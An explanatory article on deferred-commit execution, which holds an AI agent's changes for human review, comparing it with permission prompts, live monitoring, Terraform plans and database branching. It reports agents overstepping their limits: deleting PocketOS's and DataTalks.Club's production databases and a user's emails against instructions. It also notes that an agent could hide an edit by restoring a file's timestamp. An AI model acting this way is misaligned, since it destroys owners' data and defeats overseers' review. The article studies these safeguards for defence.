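# Deferred-commit execution: reviewing an AI agent's changes before they take effect

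## What is deferred-commit execution, and what problem does it address?

Deferred-commit execution lets an AI agent finish its work before any of its changes take effect on real systems. The agent works on copies of files and data, and a queue holds any messages it tries to send. At the end, a person receives the whole batch of proposed changes to approve or reject. The method addresses the problem that agents act faster than people can follow, and some of their actions are hard or impossible to undo.

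Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Some calls only read information, while others have side effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own memory, such as a written file, a sent email, or a payment.

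Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug that put wrong amounts on some invoices. The agent edits the code that calculates invoices. It then migrates a database table, changing the table's structure and converting its existing rows. Finally, it emails the 40 customers whose invoices were wrong. A programmer can reverse the code edit in a minute but can't unsend the emails. The migration is harder to reverse than the code edit because the conversion can discard old values, and new invoices may be added before anyone reverses it.

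For the code edit, programmers have long had most of what a deferred commit needs. The agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach. Its edits then appear as a diff, a line-by-line listing of what it added and removed. The diff goes into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, use an agent's pull request as their running example: the reviewer examines the diff, the automated test results and the project's policies, and the merge is the irreversible step. That step is the commit, the moment when waiting changes become real and visible to others. (Git, the usual version-control program, also uses "commit" for a saved snapshot that may still be private. On a pull request, the commit in the sense meant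 here is the merge.)

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cordon* that sandboxing alone protects the host machine but leaves open which results should move into the real workspace and which outward actions should go ahead. Deferred commit adds staging, which holds proposed changes in a copy or a queue, and a change set, which is the batch that a person approves in one decision. In the billing job, the change set would have to include the table and the emails, neither of which comes with a pull request.

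### Why watching the agent is not enough

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed storage volumes to be deleted. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the same volume, so the command deleted those too. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

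The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered. According to Railway, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and the company also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

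The agent deleted the database in a single call, which matters more than the nine seconds that made the headlines. Even if the agent had been slower, there was no intermediate state in which someone watching could have stopped it and prevented the damage. Written rules did not help either, since by Crane's account both Cursor's instructions and the project's own told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked. Railway already had a form of deferred commit. Abdelwahab notes that its dashboard collected changes into a reviewable diff and allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. But staging protects only the changes that pass through it, and the agent's command went through an older interface that had neither the diff nor the undo period.

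Live intervention, in which a person watches an agent as it runs and stops or redirects it, can also fail when the damage comes in many small steps. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* on Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta and had an agent managing email. The agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports the loss of hundreds of emails and repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, and by then the emails had been deleted.

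Most runs leave a person little time to react. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches instead require sustained attention, and the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that individually low-stakes steps may add up to severe consequences, and that reviewing all of them would cancel the autonomy people deploy agents for.

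Watching an agent work is still useful. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, even though they also let it run without approvals more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction. Such steering works when a mistake takes minutes to unfold, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database.

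### Four moments for a human check

A person can check an agent's work before each action, during the run, at commit, or afterwards with some way to undo it. Chen and colleagues sort existing safeguards by when they act and find that early checks can block damage but are based on little evidence, while later checks use more evidence but may come too late.

| Moment of the check | What the person can see | What the person can still prevent |
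|---|---|---|
| Before each action | One command or email at a time, before its result exists | That action and everything after it |
| During the run | A moving log of edits, queries and sent emails | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
| At commit | The code diff, the table changes and all 40 emails together | Every effect that the system has managed to hold back |
| After the fact | The real outcome, including customers' replies | Further harm, and past effects only where an undo exists |

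With the familiar permission prompt, a person approves each action before it runs. One prompt, read attentively, would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. But the person has to judge each command from its text, and some harms arise only from a combination of commands. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that, while investigating an outage, reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the on-call team. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, and the leak arises only because the summary draws on the secret and the message draws on the summary.

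The number of prompts is also a problem. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Prompts also encourage people to approve actions without thinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for an automated replacement, reports that users approve 97% of prompts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a more selective form of approval, in which the system asks for confirmation only before high-impact actions and the agent continues with any work that does not depend on the held action. The billing agent could keep testing its invoice code while the migration waited for a person's approval. This is partway to deferred commit, but the person still has to make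 the decisions one at a time.

Only checking during the run can cut wasted work short. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, a person who notices in the second minute can save it an hour of work in the wrong direction. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they used real-time monitoring alongside setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, and reviewing afterwards. How well monitoring protects against side effects depends on how quickly the person reacts. Someone who spots a wrong amount in the twelfth of 40 emails can stop the remaining 28, but 12 have already been sent.

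The agent has stopped by the time of commit, so the reviewer has time to compare the emails with the new invoice code, ask a colleague, or come back later. The batch also contains evidence that no single call contains. Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky multi-step workflows, and ordinary execution let a policy-violating effect through in every one. Checks that they modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before commit, and their own system, which validates the whole task before releasing anything, stopped all 45. The comparison is their own. Because software did the checking, the result shows that the batch holds enough information to find such violations, but not that a human reviewer would find them.

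Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch AI errors, and conclude that people must assess an agent's operations while it runs. This is a reasonable objection to deferred commit, because a change set records the agent's proposed changes but not necessarily how it arrived at them. An email with an amount taken from the wrong column looks as tidy as a correct one. But they also hold that the steps arrive too fast for meaningful review, so reviewing during the run would not obviously help. Deferred commit gives the reviewer time, though whether people use that time well is an empirical question.

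A person who checks a change after it takes effect has the best evidence, because they can see what actually happened. Railway adopted this kind of check after the PocketOS deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volume deletions sent through its programming interface would now be "soft" for 48 hours, meaning the data could still be recovered during that time. If the rule had applied in April, Crane could probably have restored the database that same afternoon.

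Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, one at a time. It still suggests that most individual actions could be undone if they went wrong, and that holding effects back matters most for the few that can't be. I think this slightly understates the value of a check at commit, because reversible damage still does harm until someone undoes it.

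PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that traditional tools such as kill switches and rollbacks may not work at all for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

### GitLab's speculative execution proposal

GitLab is a platform where teams store code, track bugs and tasks as "issues", and review one another's changes. When an agent posts a comment or creates an issue there, the change takes effect immediately. GitLab sends notifications and triggers webhooks (automatic messages to other programs), and it has no built-in undo. GitLab's *UX Proposal* describes a way to review such changes before they take effect, which it calls "speculative execution".

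The user starts a flow, GitLab's term for an agent's multi-step job, and no permission window appears. The agent reads real data throughout, but the platform holds its writes in a buffer instead of applying them to the project. When the flow ends, the user gets a notice that changes await review. The proposal's example has three: an issue comment that names the likely cause of a bug, a new issue for follow-up work, and an edit to a login-session file that adds 14 lines and removes 3. They appear in a structured diff, which lists changes to comments, labels and other fields as well as lines of code. The user can approve all the changes, approve some or reject them all. The platform then applies the approved changes atomically, all together or not at all, and only then sends notifications and triggers webhooks.

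GitLab argues for this design because a review at the end of the run lets people decide whether to consent to specific comments and edits, whereas with a permission prompt before the run they have to agree without knowing what the flow will produce.

Selective approval is difficult because the platform has to track which changes depend on which. If the user rejects a new issue, a later change that relied on it may no longer make sense. In the billing job, someone who approves the new code but rejects the migration could end up with invoice software that requires a table structure the database does not have. The commit step also has to detect conflicts, because a colleague may update the same branch between the run and the approval. Holding back notifications would require deep changes to GitLab's event system.

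GitLab has not shipped any of this. The proposal describes the design as "a long-term architectural concept, not a near-term roadmap item", and its author presents the list of engineering changes as an AI's suggestion of what the work might involve. The proposal is useful as a clear design, but it offers no evidence yet of how the design performs. It also covers only GitLab's own project data, so the buffer would hold the billing agent's code edit, but the production database and the email service would each need their own staging.

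## What do plan-and-apply infrastructure tools show about reviewing changes in advance?

Cloud engineers were previewing changes to live systems long before coding agents existed. Many of them practise infrastructure as code: they describe servers, databases and networks in text files, and a program creates or alters the real ones to match. To get a bigger database, for example, an engineer changes a number in a file. The file can go through a pull request like any other code, but the diff shows only the edited text, not its effects. A one-word edit that deletes a database can look much like one that changes a label. Infrastructure tools therefore work out the consequences before changing anything and list them in a change set for approval.

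HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool of this kind. Its "plan" command previews changes, and its "apply" command commits them.

### From an edit to a change

Terraform works with three things: the configuration (the files people write), the state (its own record of the objects it manages) and the real system. Plug-ins known as providers translate between Terraform and a particular service, such as Amazon's cloud, AWS. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* and HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* describe the cycle:

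1. Terraform reads the state, which lists the real objects it manages.
2. It refreshes that record by requesting the current settings of each listed object from the cloud service.
3. It compares the refreshed record with the configuration.
4. It lists the actions that would make the two match. These can be creations, updates in place, deletions, or replacements, in which Terraform deletes an object and creates a new one.
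5. If the user asks for it, Terraform saves the plan to a file.
6. On apply, it locks the state against other Terraform runs, carries out the actions in order of dependency, records the results and releases the lock.

The managed objects don't change until step 6. The refresh covers only objects recorded in the state file. If that file is missing, Terraform doesn't detect a running database that it created last year, so it plans to create another. apparentlymart, in *Issues with Terraform State Management*, described this years ago as an easy way to end up with duplicates.

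Terraform takes approval in two ways. Without a saved plan, the apply command makes a new one, shows it and waits for someone to type "yes". With a saved plan, it starts immediately, because Terraform treats passing it the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The auto-approve option skips the prompt for a new plan too, even for deletions. apparentlymart saw users mix the two up by saving a plan and then running apply without naming the file, so that Terraform made a second plan. This seemed to work until the second plan differed slightly from the first.

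### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose the billing agent also tidies up the company's infrastructure files. It adds two alarms, corrects the labels on five servers, and turns on storage encryption for the billing database by changing "false" to "true". AWS can't encrypt the storage of an existing database instance in place, so the provider treats that setting as one that forces a replacement. The end of the plan might look like this:

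```
  # aws_db_instance.billing must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "billing" {
      ~ endpoint          = "billing.internal:5432" -> (known after apply)
      ~ id                = "db-billing" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (50 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 3 to add, 5 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The layout follows HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, where the replaced object is only a randomly generated name. The marker "-/+" means destroy, then create. The plan contains everything a careful reader needs to stop the change, but it is easy to miss. The summary line counts the replacement as one addition and one deletion, without showing that the deleted object is the database. A reviewer who reads the pull request instead of the plan sees encryption being switched on, which looks like an improvement.

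The plan also describes the database server but not its contents, so no line mentions the invoices, even though the new database would start out empty. The 50 hidden attributes include the setting that determines whether AWS makes a final backup before deleting the old database, and deletion protection, which would make AWS refuse the deletion if enabled. Both are hidden because the agent did not change them. Hiding unchanged settings keeps plans readable, but these two affect how much damage the mistake would do.

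Software can catch replacements more reliably than a tired reader can. Terraform can export the plan as structured data, where a replacement appears as a "delete" followed by a "create", with a reason code indicating that an update in place was impossible. A team could write a short rule that blocks any plan that would delete a database. Such a rule would be useful on AWS, as AWS Administration Cookbook's *Change sets* identifies Amazon's managed databases as a particular problem for this kind of change.

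### Where the plan and the result differ

Some values, such as the address of a new database, do not exist until the change happens, so the plan marks them "known after apply". Configurations often also contain data sources, which look up existing information such as the ID of a network. According to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*, Terraform tries to do these lookups during planning but sometimes has to postpone them until apply. Any setting that depends on a postponed lookup is then also unknown in the plan.

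In *Data sources forcing replacement even though nothing has changed*, a user posting as cbus-guy complained that an unknown network ID made Terraform plan a replacement on every run. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* covers a milder version, in which the plan lists updates that never happen. Listing too many changes is safer than listing too few, but reviewers who repeatedly see false updates have some reason to skim later ones.

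Drift occurs when people or other programs change the real system without going through Terraform, so that it no longer matches the configuration. The refresh step catches much of it, unless someone turns the refresh off to save time. IBM support explains that newer versions of Terraform print a notice about outside changes only when those changes relate to something the plan would modify. If a manual change conflicts with the configuration, the plan still includes an update that would reverse it, but the system may have changed outside Terraform even when the plan shows no notice.

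Limited read access can also make a plan wrong. Some cloud services return "not found" when a request lacks permission to read an object, and HashiCorp support warns that Terraform may then plan to create something that already exists. Anyone restricting an agent's access can withhold write access without this risk.

A plan can also go out of date between review and apply. The reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform checks for this. Each version of the state has a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a lineage, an identifier shared by every version in the series. A saved plan contains both values from the state it was based on. On apply, Terraform compares them with the latest state's values and refuses to continue unless both match.

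This check compares the plan with Terraform's state, which is its record of the system, and not with the system itself. In HashiCorp's tutorial on applying changes, the user saves a plan to put a file into a storage bucket, then deliberately deletes the bucket with AWS's own tools. The state has not changed, so the plan passes the check, and the apply fails only when AWS reports that the bucket does not exist. That failure is harmless, but it would be worse if an approved update succeeded and overwrote a fix that a colleague had made by hand since the plan was saved. When Terraform does reject a stale plan, it can't show what has changed since. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* recommends making a new plan and comparing the two as text.

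Planning also runs code, because providers are programs that contact real services with real credentials during a plan. HashiCorp's rule is that Terraform can only read from data sources, but whether a lookup has side effects depends on the code behind it. One data source, named "external", runs whatever local program the configuration specifies and uses its output. An agent that can edit the configuration can therefore run any command it chooses during a supposedly harmless preview, so a plan from an untrusted author needs its own sandbox.

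Finally, an apply can fail halfway, and Terraform does not roll back the part it has completed. It records the completed changes, releases the lock and exits. Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* (2026) describes a routine case in which the plan had been checked, but the account lacked a permission that only the apply needed. Some objects were created and others were not, and the fix was to add the permission and apply again. For undoing the changes instead, HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends reverting the configuration, then reviewing and applying a new plan. In the billing example, this would create another unencrypted database, also empty.

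### CloudFormation change sets and Kubernetes dry runs

AWS's infrastructure tool, CloudFormation, works from a template, and its preview is called a change set. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* describes how a user submits a modified template, inspects the resulting list of changes, and then executes or deletes the change set. A user can prepare several change sets for the same system, but executing one removes the rest because they no longer apply. CloudFormation also checks for common causes of failure, such as name conflicts and exceeded quotas, while it creates the change set, but AWS does not guarantee that the update will succeed. For the database example, CloudFormation has a small advantage over Terraform's summary line because each modified object has a field named "Replacement", as AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* shows.

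For years, an ordinary CloudFormation change set compared the new template only with the old one, so it ignored drift, meaning changes made to the live system outside the template. AWS introduced drift-aware change sets on 18 November 2025, partly because engineers often alter live systems by hand during outages, and a later deployment could then have unexpected effects (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that they compare the live settings, the last deployed template and the new template, so a reviewer can see that a deployment would undo an emergency fix. If the deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the settings that were live beforehand, including the emergency fix.

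CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets still compare passwords and other secrets with their last deployed values instead of the live ones, and they fall back on the old comparison for about two dozen resource types. They also bring every resource into line with the template, including ones the author never edited, so the reviewer has more changes to judge, although the picture is more accurate.

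Kubernetes runs applications across a cluster of machines. Every change reaches it as a request to a central API server, which fills in default values, checks the request and stores the result. A dry run on the user's computer can't fully reproduce that process, so Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) proposed sending the request to the server with a dry-run flag, so that it goes through every normal step except storage. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes the finished feature, which returns the object that the server would have stored.

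Those steps can include admission webhooks, which are services that teams add to inspect or alter each request before it is stored. Some webhooks also change other systems, so a dry run that triggered them would have real side effects. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each webhook must therefore declare either that it never has side effects ("None") or that it suppresses them during a dry run ("NoneOnDryRun"). If a webhook has declared neither, the server does not call it, and the dry run fails.

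This is the best idea in the three tools for anyone building staging for agents. The server refuses the preview by default, so a component that nobody has thought about can't cause an effect unnoticed. However, this relies on trusting the webhook's author, because the server doesn't test the declaration.

Kubernetes is also stricter than Terraform about stale changes. Every stored object carries a version, and Kubernetes' *API Overview* explains that the server rejects a full update based on an outdated one with a "409 Conflict" error. Here the version belongs to the live object itself, so there is no separate record that could fall behind. (The smaller updates known as patches can leave the version out, and then skip this check.)

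Kubernetes dry runs have two limits that matter for agents. First, a dry run stops before the change is stored, and Kubernetes starts containers only after storing it, so a dry run cannot reveal that the new version of an application will crash on startup. Second, a dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so an agent that can preview a change can also make it by leaving out one parameter. To prevent this, a team would have to put a service between the agent and Kubernetes that holds the credentials and sends only dry runs until a person approves. Previewing and applying are easier to separate in Terraform, because planning mostly needs read access and a team can reserve write access for the apply.

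### When a coding agent ran Terraform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to delete the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The incident involved two plans, and Grigorev saw only one of them.

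Grigorev wanted to add a new website to his existing Terraform setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the projects separate, but he overruled it. Claude then ran a plan, which proposed creating about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. This was the missing-state problem again, because the state file was still on his old laptop and Terraform planned everything from scratch. He saw at once that the plan was wrong, but he had switched off permission prompts, so Terraform was already applying it as he read. He stopped the run after it had created some duplicates.

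He then asked the agent to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. It began deleting them through AWS's command-line tool, which involves no Terraform plan. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder from his old laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the whole production system. Grigorev did not notice, and when the agent proposed running "terraform destroy" because it would be simpler than deleting items one by one, he let it go ahead, still thinking of the duplicates.

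That command normally shows a list of deletions and waits for a "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command was auto-approved, and nobody reads the list in either account. He approved the agent's description of a command. The list would have been accurate, because the state file was now the right one, and it would have included the production database, the private network and the load balancers. I think he would very probably have stopped the command if he had read the list, given how quickly he spotted the hundred unexpected creations.

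A saved plan might have prevented the deletion even if no one had reviewed it again. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it swapped the state files, that plan would have recorded the lineage of the new laptop's state. The old laptop's state had a different lineage, so Terraform should have refused to apply the plan. Instead, the agent ran the command directly, so Terraform made a new plan from whatever state file was in the folder.

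Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also happened because the file was swapped and nobody read the list.

The deletion also removed the automated backups. AWS support found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. As with PocketOS, the recovery depended on a copy the owner did not know existed. Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure with Terraform, and the courses came back online with their homework intact. He had to upgrade his support contract to get a fast response, which added about 10% to his bill.

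Grigorev's new rule is a manual form of deferred commit. He has a plan generated, then reads it and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and started keeping backups that Terraform does not manage. In the interview, he argues that restricting what an agent can reach works better than blocking particular commands, since a capable agent can find another way to do the same thing. The cleanup supports his argument, because an agent with AWS credentials can delete a database without Terraform, so a rule about reading Terraform plans covers only part of what the agent can do.

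This is one incident, described by the person responsible, and it doesn't show how often agents use Terraform without trouble. It does show that making a plan informative is a separate problem from giving the reviewer a chance to act on it. The first plan was informative enough for an expert to spot the error in moments, but the process gave him no time to act and then skipped the second plan altogether.

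### What carries over to other agents

Terraform can predict changes because people declare the result they want, and because a provider can read the current settings and contains rules for getting from one to the other. Most agent work lacks at least one of these. The original billing job shows how uneven the fit is:

| Feature | What it depends on | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Applying exactly what the reviewer saw | A fixed list of operations | Works for the code edit, the migration script and the text of all 40 emails |
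| Rejecting stale changes | A version number on whatever the change affects | Works for the code; the database needs added checks; a sent invoice has no version to compare |
| Flagging destructive changes | Rules that someone wrote for each type of object | Possible for dropping a table; very hard for an arbitrary script |
| Predicting the result without running anything | A declared goal and readable current settings | Fails for the migration, whose effect depends on the data in each row |

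The practice in the first row is the easiest to apply elsewhere, because any system can store a batch of proposed actions, show it to a person and later carry out only that batch. An agent platform could also adapt the Kubernetes rule about side effects by requiring each tool to declare how it behaves in a preview and refusing to preview any tool that has not. Marking unknown values is also useful for agents. If the email service will assign a tracking number only when it sends a message, the change set should mark the number as unknown instead of omitting or inventing it.

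Terraform's prediction is harder to reproduce with an AI agent. Terraform computes its list of changes from the configuration and the state, and the same program then carries them out. If an agent lists what it is going to do, that list is a description by the same model whose judgement is under review, and nothing forces the agent's later actions to match it. Grigorev accepted this sort of description when he agreed to the destroy command.

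Agents also choose each step based on the result of the last one. The billing agent can't list its 40 emails until it has run the corrected code and found which invoices were wrong, so there is no complete configuration to plan from at the start. For work like this, the system has to let the agent carry out its steps on a copy, then build the change set from what the agent did.

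## How are an agent's changes held back while it works?

An agent that works on a copy must be able to use it like the original. When it edits a file and runs the tests, the tests must run on the edited version, while a colleague who opens the same file still gets the old one. Such a private version of files or data is called shadow state, and it takes few resources to create for both files and databases. The system queues emails and other outward actions instead, because the agent can't have a private copy of a customer's inbox.

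### Files

The simplest shadow state is a full duplicate of the project folder, but duplicating a large project for every task takes time and disk space. Copy-on-write saves most of that time and space because the copy starts out sharing all its data with the original, and the system duplicates only the parts that change.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, apply this idea in BranchFS, an open-source file system for agents. BranchFS sits on top of an ordinary folder and handles every read and write that goes through it. It therefore also captures changes by programs that the agent starts, such as a package installer. Each private workspace is a branch, and each branch has a delta layer, a directory that holds only the differences from the original. In the billing job, it would work like this:

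1. The agent reads the invoice code. The delta layer is empty, so BranchFS returns the original file.
2. The agent changes one line. BranchFS copies the whole file into the delta layer and makes the change there.
3. The agent runs the tests. BranchFS finds the file in the delta layer and returns the changed version.
4. The agent deletes an old file of tax rates. BranchFS leaves the original alone and puts a deletion marker, or "tombstone", in the delta layer. Without the marker, the next lookup would reach the original and the deleted file would seem to come back.

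A branch can have branches of its own. To find a file, the system then checks the current delta layer, each parent branch in order and finally the original folder, stopping at the first copy of the file or the first tombstone.

Aborting a branch discards its delta layer. Committing applies the branch's deletions to the parent first, then its changed files. In slides for the Open Source Summit 2026, Wang and Zheng explain that this order matters when an agent deletes a file and then creates a new one with the same name. If the deletions came last, the commit could remove the new file.

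The commit then raises a counter on the parent, which invalidates all sibling branches. Those branches started from files that are now out of date, so their next file operation fails with an error. This suits an agent that tries several fixes in parallel and keeps the first one that passes the tests. The parent folder is also read-only while branches exist, which rules out merge conflicts.

Wang and Zheng measured branch creation in BranchFS at 292 to 317 microseconds, with no clear difference between folders of 100 and 10,000 files. Committing a 1 KB change took 317 microseconds, and a 1 MB change took 2.1 milliseconds. They estimate that a call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so these delays would hardly slow an agent down. Reading files slows down more, to 19% of normal speed by default and 82% in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files. Wang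 and Zheng evaluated only speed, on a single machine, and did not test what happens if the computer crashes while a commit is copying files.

BranchFS isolates files but not running programs. If a rejected branch has started a test server, something else has to shut it down. The paper therefore proposes branch(), a new system call (a request from a program to the core of the operating system) that would create a workspace and its processes together and end them together. It was only a design in the paper, but the later slides report a working prototype, built as three patches to Linux 6.17 and tested in an emulator. The prototype is not part of standard Linux, and the barrier that should stop sibling branches from interfering with each other's processes does not work yet.

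### Keeping a branch until someone reviews it

BranchFS was built for a race in which a branch commits as soon as its tests pass. Human review takes longer, so the branch has to remain after the agent's run ends. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox that can use BranchFS for storage, can commit the captured file changes when it exits, discard them, or keep them, which is the option deferred commit needs.

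A read-only parent is also impractical if the review takes all afternoon, because nobody else could edit the invoice code until it ended. The project's current documentation, Multikernel's *BranchFS*, describes a looser arrangement than the paper: each branch receives a snapshot of its parent at creation, and sibling branches keep working after one of them commits. However, it mentions no check for conflicting edits, so if two branches change the same file, the second commit would presumably overwrite the first.

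Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, deals with this problem through a three-way merge. The system keeps a baseline, which is a copy of the files as they were when the agent started. At commit, it compares the baseline, the live file and the agent's version:

- If the live file has not changed, the agent's version replaces it.
- If the agent and a colleague changed different lines, the system combines their edits.
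- If they changed the same lines in incompatible ways, the system stops the whole commit before touching any live file and reports the line numbers.

Edits to different lines can still clash. A colleague might rename a function on line 1 while the agent adds a call to the old name on line 40. Aegis OS can therefore run a command, such as a compiler check, on the merged version before it changes the live files. In Zhao's tests, the system caught all ten conflicts on the same lines and all ten between different lines. The protection depends on which command is run, since a compiler would detect a missing function but not a wrong tax rate.

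Aegis OS also has to work out which files the agent changed. To save time, it skips files whose size and modification time match the baseline. An agent could hide an edit by keeping the file the same size and restoring its old timestamp, but Zhao points out that the commit would then leave the edit out too. Any staging system would benefit from using the same list of changes for the diff and the commit, because a change missing from the diff then can't reach the real files.

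### Databases

BranchFS would work poorly for a large database because it copies whole files, so changing one invoice could mean copying many gigabytes. Database services instead use copy-on-write inside their own storage and copy much smaller pieces.

Databricks' *Branches* describes how this works in Lakebase, the company's hosted PostgreSQL service. A new branch contains pointers to its parent's data. When the agent changes data, Lakebase stores the new version only in that branch and keeps sharing the rest with the parent. Creating a branch therefore takes no longer for a large database than for a small one, and it does not slow down production. Changing 1 GB in a branch of a 100 GB database adds about 1 GB of billed storage if the branch has an expiry date, but Databricks charges for the full size of a permanent branch. Neon's *Branching* describes the same approach in another hosted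 PostgreSQL service, which saves a branch's writes as a delta.

PostgreSQL itself can make fast clones on some file systems. Munro's *Introduce file_copy_method setting* describes an option that lets the operating system share disk blocks between the old database and the new one. However, *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can be connected to the source database during cloning. A billing database in constant use would therefore be interrupted every time an agent started work.

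Unlike file branches, most database branches cannot commit their changes to the parent. In Lakebase, a reset brings the parent's data into the child, but nothing copies data the other way. Databricks tells users to test a migration on a branch and then run the same migration on production. Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt, a database modelled on Git, fully supports both comparing and merging branches.

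The billing agent's change set should therefore contain the migration script, with the branch as evidence that the script worked on a recent copy. Production will probably have gained new invoices by the time someone approves the change set. The agent may also have made small fixes by hand on the branch without adding them to the script, in which case the branch looks right but the script alone would fail. Resetting the branch and running the finished script from the beginning before review is a sensible precaution.

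A database transaction is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. Holding one open until approval would avoid the need for a branch, but Ang and colleagues explain that long transactions force the database to retain old versions of its data. Such transactions also can't persist as named branches that someone could return to later.

Branching becomes harder when agents explore many alternatives at once. Ang and colleagues tested six database setups on five simulated agent workloads, and none completed all five within two hours. In a search with 1,000 steps, Neon finished 33 because its hosted service allowed only 20 live branches. Dolt finished 170 because its reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated. A newer system, *Git4Data* (2026), handled 1,000 agents branching at the same time with negligible overhead per branch, and the remaining bottleneck was the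 agents' shared computing power and disk access. The billing job needs only one or two branches, so these limits would matter mainly to a company running many agents.

A more immediate danger for the billing job is isolating the files but not the database. The agent's copy of the project includes a settings file, which may contain the address and password of the production database. If it does, running the code in an isolated folder would still change real invoices. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. If the system branches only the running program, the program's changes still reach the real database, and if it branches only the database, the program may continue with outdated information in memory.

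Their solution is to branch everything the session depends on. If a component doesn't support branching, the system can save the state of the whole environment, including memory. Their preliminary tool did this for 1 GB of files and memory in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container-based method. In the billing job, it would be enough to replace the database address in the agent's copy with the branch's address and give the agent a password that works only on the branch.

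### Outward actions: a Slack message in Cordon

Cordon, the research system by Chen and colleagues, combines shadow state for files with an effect outbox, a queue that holds outward actions until commit. Their main example is the outage investigation, in which a summary could leak a secret from the logs. The agent also saves a note about the fix and messages the on-call team on Slack.

Cordon intercepts each tool call at dispatch, when the tool's name and arguments are final but the agent's software has not yet carried out the call. It then assigns the call to the current task. If the tool's effects cannot be described in advance, Cordon either rejects the call or records it as a violation. Kubernetes has a similar rule for undeclared side effects.

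The four calls then go as follows:

1. **Reading the logs.** The agent gets the real logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. **Writing the summary.** Cordon records a link from the logs to the summary. Such links form a lineage graph, which shows which results influenced later results, file changes and messages.
3. **Saving the note.** Cordon writes the note to shadow state. The agent can read it back, but it does not appear in the real workspace.
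4. **Sending the message.** Cordon puts the message in the outbox with its destination, its place in the lineage graph and its approval status. Slack receives nothing.

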